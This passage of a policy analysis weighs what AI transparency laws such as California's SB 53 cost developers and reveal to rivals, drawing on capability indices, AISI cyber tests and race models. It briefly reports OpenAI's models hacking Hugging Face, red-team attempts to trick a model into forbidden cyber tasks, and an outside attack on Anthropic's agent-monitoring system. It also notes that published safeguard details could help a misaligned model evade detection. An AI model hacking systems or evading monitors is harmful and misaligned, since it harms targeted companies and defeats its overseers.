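The $150 hourly rate probably understates the cost of legal review. Claude's analysis includes up to 500 hours of legal and compliance work. If outside lawyers did all of that work at $1,000 an hour, the higher first-year estimate would double to about $845,000.

A delayed release could cost far more than the paperwork. Suppose a company has $50 billion in annual revenue and a new model would raise its sales by 5%. Each week of delay would cost it about $48 million in sales, more than 100 times Claude's estimate for a full year of paperwork. The cost of disclosure therefore depends mainly on whether the transparency report delays the release.

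Publication duties need not slow a developer, because it can write most of the report while it finishes testing the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers topics including weapons, cyberattacks, external testing and the monitoring of released models. Google still released Argon and three other Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The releases might have come slightly sooner without the report, but it clearly did not prevent Google from releasing four models in about five weeks.

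Differences between state laws will add some cost from 2027. A developer could meet both incident deadlines by reporting everything within New York's 72 hours, though it would have less time to investigate than California's 15 days allow. It would still need the annual audit that Illinois requires, which is a conduct rule rather than a publication duty. The industry association CCIA argues that mandatory audits create inflexible costs without making models safer.

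In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed, which also suggests that the law has been tolerable for large companies, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). But OpenAI's models had just hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to show concern about safety, so the request is only weak evidence about how much the law burdens developers.

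### Who falls above and below the thresholds

SB 53 applies in full to very few companies. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About 15 more were between 10^25 and 10^26, enough for the EU's strictest duties but not for the American state laws. From these figures, CSIS concluded that the state laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. The true number of companies is probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use and SB 53 also counts unreleased models.

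The revenue threshold spares new companies most of the duties, even if they train a frontier model. The law should therefore deter far fewer entrants than the GDPR, which applied even to hobbyists.

New companies have continued to release capable models. In July 2026, the start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small, which scored about as well on Epoch's index as OpenAI's GPT-5 had when it came out 11 months earlier. But one entrant doesn't show how many others would have appeared without the law.

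Few companies would gain by keeping their revenue below $500 million to avoid the law. Suppose a developer keeps 40 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales and compliance would cost it $420,000 a year. It would earn that back on $1.05 million of extra sales, so staying below the threshold would be profitable only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and about $501 million. If all its duties together cost $5 million, the upper limit would rise to $512.5 million. Europe's accounting thresholds are only a few million euros of sales, so many more firms are close to them.

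The computing threshold might be easier to avoid, since a developer planning a run slightly above 10^26 operations could shorten it. *Beyond Training* (2026) also discusses ways to get frontier performance from less training. But a single model above the threshold makes a large company a frontier developer, so the company would have to keep every model below it. Giving up its most powerful model would usually cost the company much more than complying.

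### Releases and capabilities since January 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Counting only the releases that beat a company's own previous best score leaves out minor updates and cheaper versions. In Epoch AI's data, four leading developers had this record:

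| Developer | Releases that set a company record in 2025 | Same, January–July 2026 | Best score, end of 2024 | Best score, end of 2025 | Best score, end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 3 | 143 | 155 | 162 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 4 | 134 | 150 | 162 |
| Google | 4 | 1 | 135 | 153 | 155 |
| xAI | 3 | 2 | 131 | 147 | 154 |
| Total | 17 | 10 | – | – | – |

The four companies set about 1.4 records a month in both periods. Google improved little in the first seven months of 2026, but this was temporary. In October, its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

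The best score from any developer also kept rising, by about 12 points between December 2024 and December 2025 and by another 7 points in the six months to June 2026. That is about 13 points a year before SB 53 took effect and 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch describes the trend since September 2024 as a steady rise of 14 points a year.

The difference between 13 and 15 points is not evidence that progress sped up, because a leading model's score has a margin of error of about three points in either direction, and Epoch revises its scores. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart give it 166.

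These margins also limit what we can learn about disclosure from the index. If progress normally runs at 14 points a year, a law that slowed it by 10% would leave the best model only 1.4 points lower after a year, which is too little to detect. A law that halved the rate would leave it 7 points lower. A drastic slowdown is therefore unlikely given the data, unless something else sped up development by a similar amount.

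Tests also suggest that models are rapidly getting better at AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR has estimated that progress at Anthropic has about doubled, according to Globaia, though METR said that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

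Public scores can miss a change inside a company, because developers use some models long before they release them. Google DeepMind provided some internal evidence in October 2026, when it reported that its own capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company found no significant acceleration, even though AI wrote most of its production code. This is consistent with SB 53 having no effect, but also with a small slowdown cancelling out a small gain.

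### Why the steady pace is not a test

SB 53 required little new information from most of the companies it covers, so their progress in 2026 is weak evidence about the effect of publication. Before any state law took effect, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper by researchers at Oxford, had examined safety frameworks, model cards and similar documents from more than a dozen companies.

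There is also no good comparison group. Companies below the revenue threshold have less money and fewer chips than OpenAI or Google, and Chinese developers face different laws and have more trouble getting advanced chips. Both groups can also learn from what the covered companies publish.

Other factors can change the pace by much more than disclosure is likely to. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on its index accelerated from about 8 to 15 points a year after April 2024. It noted that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. The acceleration began well before California passed SB 53.

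Computing power, investment and the use of AI in research all continued to change in 2026. Decrypt reported that Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). If AI assistance raised the pace of development by 20% and a disclosure law reduced it by 10%, the combined effect would be:

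1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08

An observer would see development speed up by 8% and might wrongly conclude that the law was harmless.

Some release dates also changed for reasons unrelated to disclosure. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of the model's ability to find security flaws. In June the US government used export controls to block non-citizens from using Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic withdrew both models. A researcher who looked only at release dates could mistake these events for effects of SB 53.

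Anthropic's decision on 30 November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks also should not be attributed to disclosure law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend).

Finally, SB 53 may not have had enough time to affect research. When the law took effect, developers were already working on many of the models they released in early 2026. If publication makes research less profitable, companies would first change which projects they start, and those changes might not appear in public models for a year or more.

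### Better ways to measure an effect

Researchers could compare developers that published a safety framework before SB 53 with developers that had not. The law required more new disclosure from developers that had not published one, so they should have slowed down more if publication delays development. Researchers could measure the delay as the time between the end of training and a model's release.

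In a hypothetical study, six developers had frameworks and six did not. Both groups initially took 60 days on average to release a finished model. After the law, developers with frameworks take 65 days and the others take 80. The difference-in-differences estimate is:

(80 − 60) − (65 − 60) = 15 days

However, each group had only six companies, so a single chance event could produce this result. If one company without a framework had a technical problem that delayed its model by 90 days, its group's average would rise by 15 days. Companies that published early may also have had larger safety teams, which would affect how quickly they could release models regardless of the law.

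SB 53's revenue threshold allows another comparison. It applies to the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue passes $500 million in 2027 takes on the full duties in January 2028. Researchers could compare its releases before and after that date with those of a developer that just missed the threshold. There may be only one or two such pairs a year, and AI companies can grow so fast that a pair soon stops being similar. Combining several years of data would help.

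To tell whether the law slowed research or only delayed public releases, researchers need to know when a company first used each model internally. If California collected these dates along with developers' summaries of internal risks, researchers could check this even if the dates stayed confidential.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Because the study compares the same model in different markets, general technical progress cannot explain the differences between them.

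GovAI found 68 delays or non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law, especially its conduct rules on training with personal data, seemed to be the main obstacle. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the data end before the Commission could enforce its rules for general-purpose models. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was late or missing in either market.

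Researchers could use the same method when New York's law takes effect in January 2027, by checking whether developers release models later there than in other states. But they would miss the delay if a developer postponed a model nationwide while it finished its New York paperwork.

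## What do safety frameworks and evaluations reveal to rival AI developers?

A developer's safety framework and evaluation results can show rivals what its models can do and what precautions it takes, but they reveal little about how to build the models. SB 53 does not require developers to publish their training methods, which competitors would find most useful. The disclosures it does require therefore probably do developers little competitive harm. But developers that learn how close their rivals are may race harder, even if they have nothing to copy.

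### What competitors can use

The table lists the main kinds of information, roughly from least to most useful to a competitor.

| Information | What California law makes public | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | The thresholds in a large developer's safety framework | Compare them with its own policy |
| Scope of testing | A general account of risk assessments and outside evaluators | Copy the tests |
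| Safeguards | A general account of precautions | Copy the precautions |
| Capability results | A summary of results that bear on catastrophic risk | Learn that an ability is attainable |
| Internal uses of models | How the developer manages the risks; the regular risk summaries go only to the state | Estimate how much AI speeds up the developer's research |
| Training data | A broad summary, under a separate law, AB 2013 | Look for similar data |
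| Training methods | Nothing specific | Reproduce the model at lower cost |

A published threshold gives rivals little technical help. Under OpenAI's framework, a model poses a "Critical" cybersecurity risk if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A rival could adopt this definition without getting any closer to building such a model.

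A developer reveals more when it applies a threshold to a particular model. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, so competitors learned that a model much stronger at hacking was coming.

Developers can also report how well a safeguard works without explaining how to reproduce it. OpenAI tested whether users could trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber tasks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI attributed the improvement to new training techniques. Competitors can see from these figures that a large improvement is possible, but they would have to work out the techniques themselves.

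Other precautions are easy to copy from a short description. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and checking its alignment before staff can use it. A competitor that adopted the same check would benefit from OpenAI's safety work, but might develop models slightly more slowly.

### One evaluation in detail

On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from tests of whether OpenAI's models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI ran these tests itself, so the report did not come from a disclosure mandate. But a developer that summarises outside evaluations under SB 53 might publish similar facts.

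According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
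| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A rival learns from AISI's test that a model can now break into a hardened network without human help, and that the median cost fell by 61% from one version to the next. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which gives a rival a rough idea of the skills to train. A setup error made the test somewhat easier than intended, so the results may overstate what the models can do.

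The results do not show how OpenAI trained the models, what data it used or how much it spent. The $168 is the cost of using a finished model, and rivals can infer almost nothing from it about the cost of developing one.

Even so, knowing that something is possible can lead a competitor to invest. Suppose a project would cost $100 million and be worth $200 million if it succeeded. A developer that puts the chance of success at 40% expects to lose $20 million, so it does not start. If a rival's published result raises that estimate to 70%, the developer expects to gain $40 million and goes ahead. Publication would then speed up the developer's work without revealing any of the rival's methods.

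In this case, competitors already knew much of what they needed to make such a judgement. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published its report, so competitors could test the public version. The report mainly added information about how the model performed without safeguards.

Developers also reach similar abilities without reading one another's evaluations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already shown strong cyber abilities. The two companies may have been working on the same skills at the same time, so a rival that catches up quickly may not have learned from a published test.

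### Models that developers use internally

Information about models that a company uses for its own research is more sensitive, because competitors cannot test them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose what developers should reveal about models that do important internal work, such as doing AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models.

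One safety argument for disclosure is that outsiders can find weaknesses that a developer has missed. For example, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But Anthropic gave METR private access, so the example is stronger evidence for outside testing than for publication.

Charnock and colleagues think figures on computing power carry the greatest competitive risk. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal models, competitors may conclude that AI is speeding up the company's research and shift their own computing power too. Details about which models the company uses could also reveal a new training run long before release. Disclosure might then speed up development across the industry and reduce the disclosing company's lead.

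Detailed descriptions of safeguards could also help attackers, or a misaligned model, avoid detection. Companies might examine their own practices less closely if they had to publish what they found. A developer could also point to a competitor's weaker precautions to argue that its own were good enough.

To reduce these risks, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish general summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. They suggest starting with four disclosures that they think carry little risk for companies:

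- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it would respond to them
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- which safeguards it applies to internal models
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

The disclosure about abilities seems riskier than the other three. A company that reported a sudden improvement in an unreleased model would tell rivals that the improvement was possible, perhaps months before they could otherwise have known.

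Charnock and colleagues support their proposal with arguments and examples, not measurements of how competitors react. They also do not estimate how much staff time the reports would take, though they expect most of the work to come at the start.

### Training data and xAI's lawsuit

The main legal dispute over trade secrets has been about training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of the data behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, approximate size and collection dates, and whether the developer cleaned it. The law has no exemption for small companies (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 requires almost nothing beyond publication.

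Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's training data disclosure law. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It later argued that the law "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In xAI's view, even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

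This argument about proprietary cost is plausible for detailed disclosures. If a developer revealed that buying a particular collection of worked solutions had greatly improved its model's mathematics, a competitor could try to buy the same collection. The competitor would learn much less from a statement that the developer had used public websites and licensed material.

xAI argues that California's training data transparency law violates the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. The Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that the property claim may be stronger because the law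 covers models released since 2022, before developers knew they would have to disclose anything.

In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed. The appeals court heard arguments on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force, and no court has made a final ruling on whether it is constitutional.

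OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries of their data without suing over the law. Sokhansanj describes both summaries as general, especially OpenAI's, which grouped the data for all its systems into broad categories such as public material, partner data, user information and synthetic data. Popular AI reports that xAI also published a summary naming broad groups of sources while it was challenging the law in court.

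If California accepts summaries like these, competitors will learn little from them, and xAI will find it harder to show that compliance destroys a trade secret. Shen and colleagues distinguish descriptions of data from access to the data, and AB 2013 requires only descriptions. They add that outsiders can rarely verify such descriptions by studying the finished model, so a rival that relied on one could be misled.

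The lawsuit shows that xAI considers disclosure worth resisting, but a company in court has reason to exaggerate the harm. xAI's property claim applies less well to SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. But Sokhansanj warns that a ruling for xAI on its First Amendment argument could call both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into question.

### When information makes a race riskier

Disclosure can affect development even when it gives competitors nothing to copy, because it shows them how close they are to one another. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this effect in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), using a mathematical model of teams competing to build a powerful AI.

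Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Enmity, e, is how much less a team receives when a rival wins safely than when it wins safely itself.

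With two teams, the winner's safety depends on what the teams know:

| What the teams know | Winner's level of safety (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | μ ÷ 2e |
| Only their own capability | c ÷ (1 + e) |
| Both capabilities | Lead in capability ÷ e |

To illustrate the last formula, suppose e = 1, which makes losing as bad as a disaster, and the teams' capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. The weaker team would give up all its safety if that allowed it to win, which would bring its score to 0.6. To stay ahead, the stronger team must therefore limit its safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead, which makes the chance of disaster 80%.

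Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the following chances of disaster:

| μ | e | Teams know neither capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that risk can increase as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In these examples, most of the increase comes from teams learning about their own capabilities. AI developers already know a lot about their own models, so a disclosure mandate would mainly move them from the fourth column to the fifth. This shift makes no difference in the first example, raises the risk in the second and lowers it in the third.

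Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examined these opposing effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). Teams can be more careful if they discover they are far apart, but they have more reason to cut corners if they discover they are close. In the two-team example with e = 1, the chance of disaster is 30% when the lead is 0.7 and 90% when it is 0.1. Information is therefore more likely to reduce risk when one developer is well ahead.

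The leading AI developers currently seem close in capability. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same best score on Epoch's index in July 2026. But competitors can already see those scores, so SB 53 probably adds little to the pressure. Regular public reports on unreleased models could add much more.

Both models are about capabilities, whereas safety frameworks mostly describe precautions. A developer might feel able to slow down if it could see that its rivals had firmly committed to doing the same, but the commitments in many current frameworks are probably too vague to reassure it.

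### Would a frontier developer wait?

Development would slow instead if companies waited strategically, but waiting makes sense only if being first brings little extra profit, which seems unlikely for the leading AI companies.

Results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the tasks become about 56% longer in three months.

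Suppose a training run costs $500 million and has a 20% chance of failing in a way that a rival's report would reveal beforehand. Seeing the report would save the developer $100 million on average. If each month of delay costs $200 million in lost profit, waiting is worthwhile only if the report will appear within about two weeks. Waiting for SB 53's transparency reports is even less worthwhile, because a rival publishes them only when it releases a model.

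Waiting makes more sense for a company that doesn't expect to be first. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models, though AISI has since found smaller gaps. Developers of open-weight models could wait to see which abilities the leaders achieve before spending money to develop them. But they could learn much of this by using the leaders' released models, so the publication duties would probably change their plans very little.

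### Limiting what rivals learn

Lawmakers can reduce the competitive effects of disclosure while keeping some of its benefits by letting developers redact what they publish. Redaction works best when the public needs a result but not the method behind it. For example, a developer could publish how often a safeguard fails but withhold the training technique.

Delay protects information that loses its commercial value quickly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers first tell auditors and regulators which model family an internal model belongs to, and publish this after a short delay. At the rate AISI estimated, the length of tasks models can complete would grow almost sixfold in a year, so delaying capability results by a year would remove most of their competitive value. But the delay would also leave companies unaware of new hacking abilities during the months when they most needed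 to improve their defences. A regulator could warn them privately.

Confidential reporting reveals less to rivals than delayed publication does. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer's report to the AI Office must describe how it has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues note that New York's law will also require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. These reports should cause little racing or imitation unless they leak. However, other developers can't learn about better safeguards from them, and the public has to trust the regulator to act on what it reads.

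Independent auditors can check confidential information and publish only their conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment, which shows that competitors will sometimes share sensitive information with the same evaluator. An evaluator that works for several developers could pass one developer's information to another, even by accident, so it needs strict confidentiality rules.

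Audits take more of a developer's time than publishing a document it has already written. If developers slow down once Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028, the time spent on audits is a more likely cause than anything rivals learn from the published summary.
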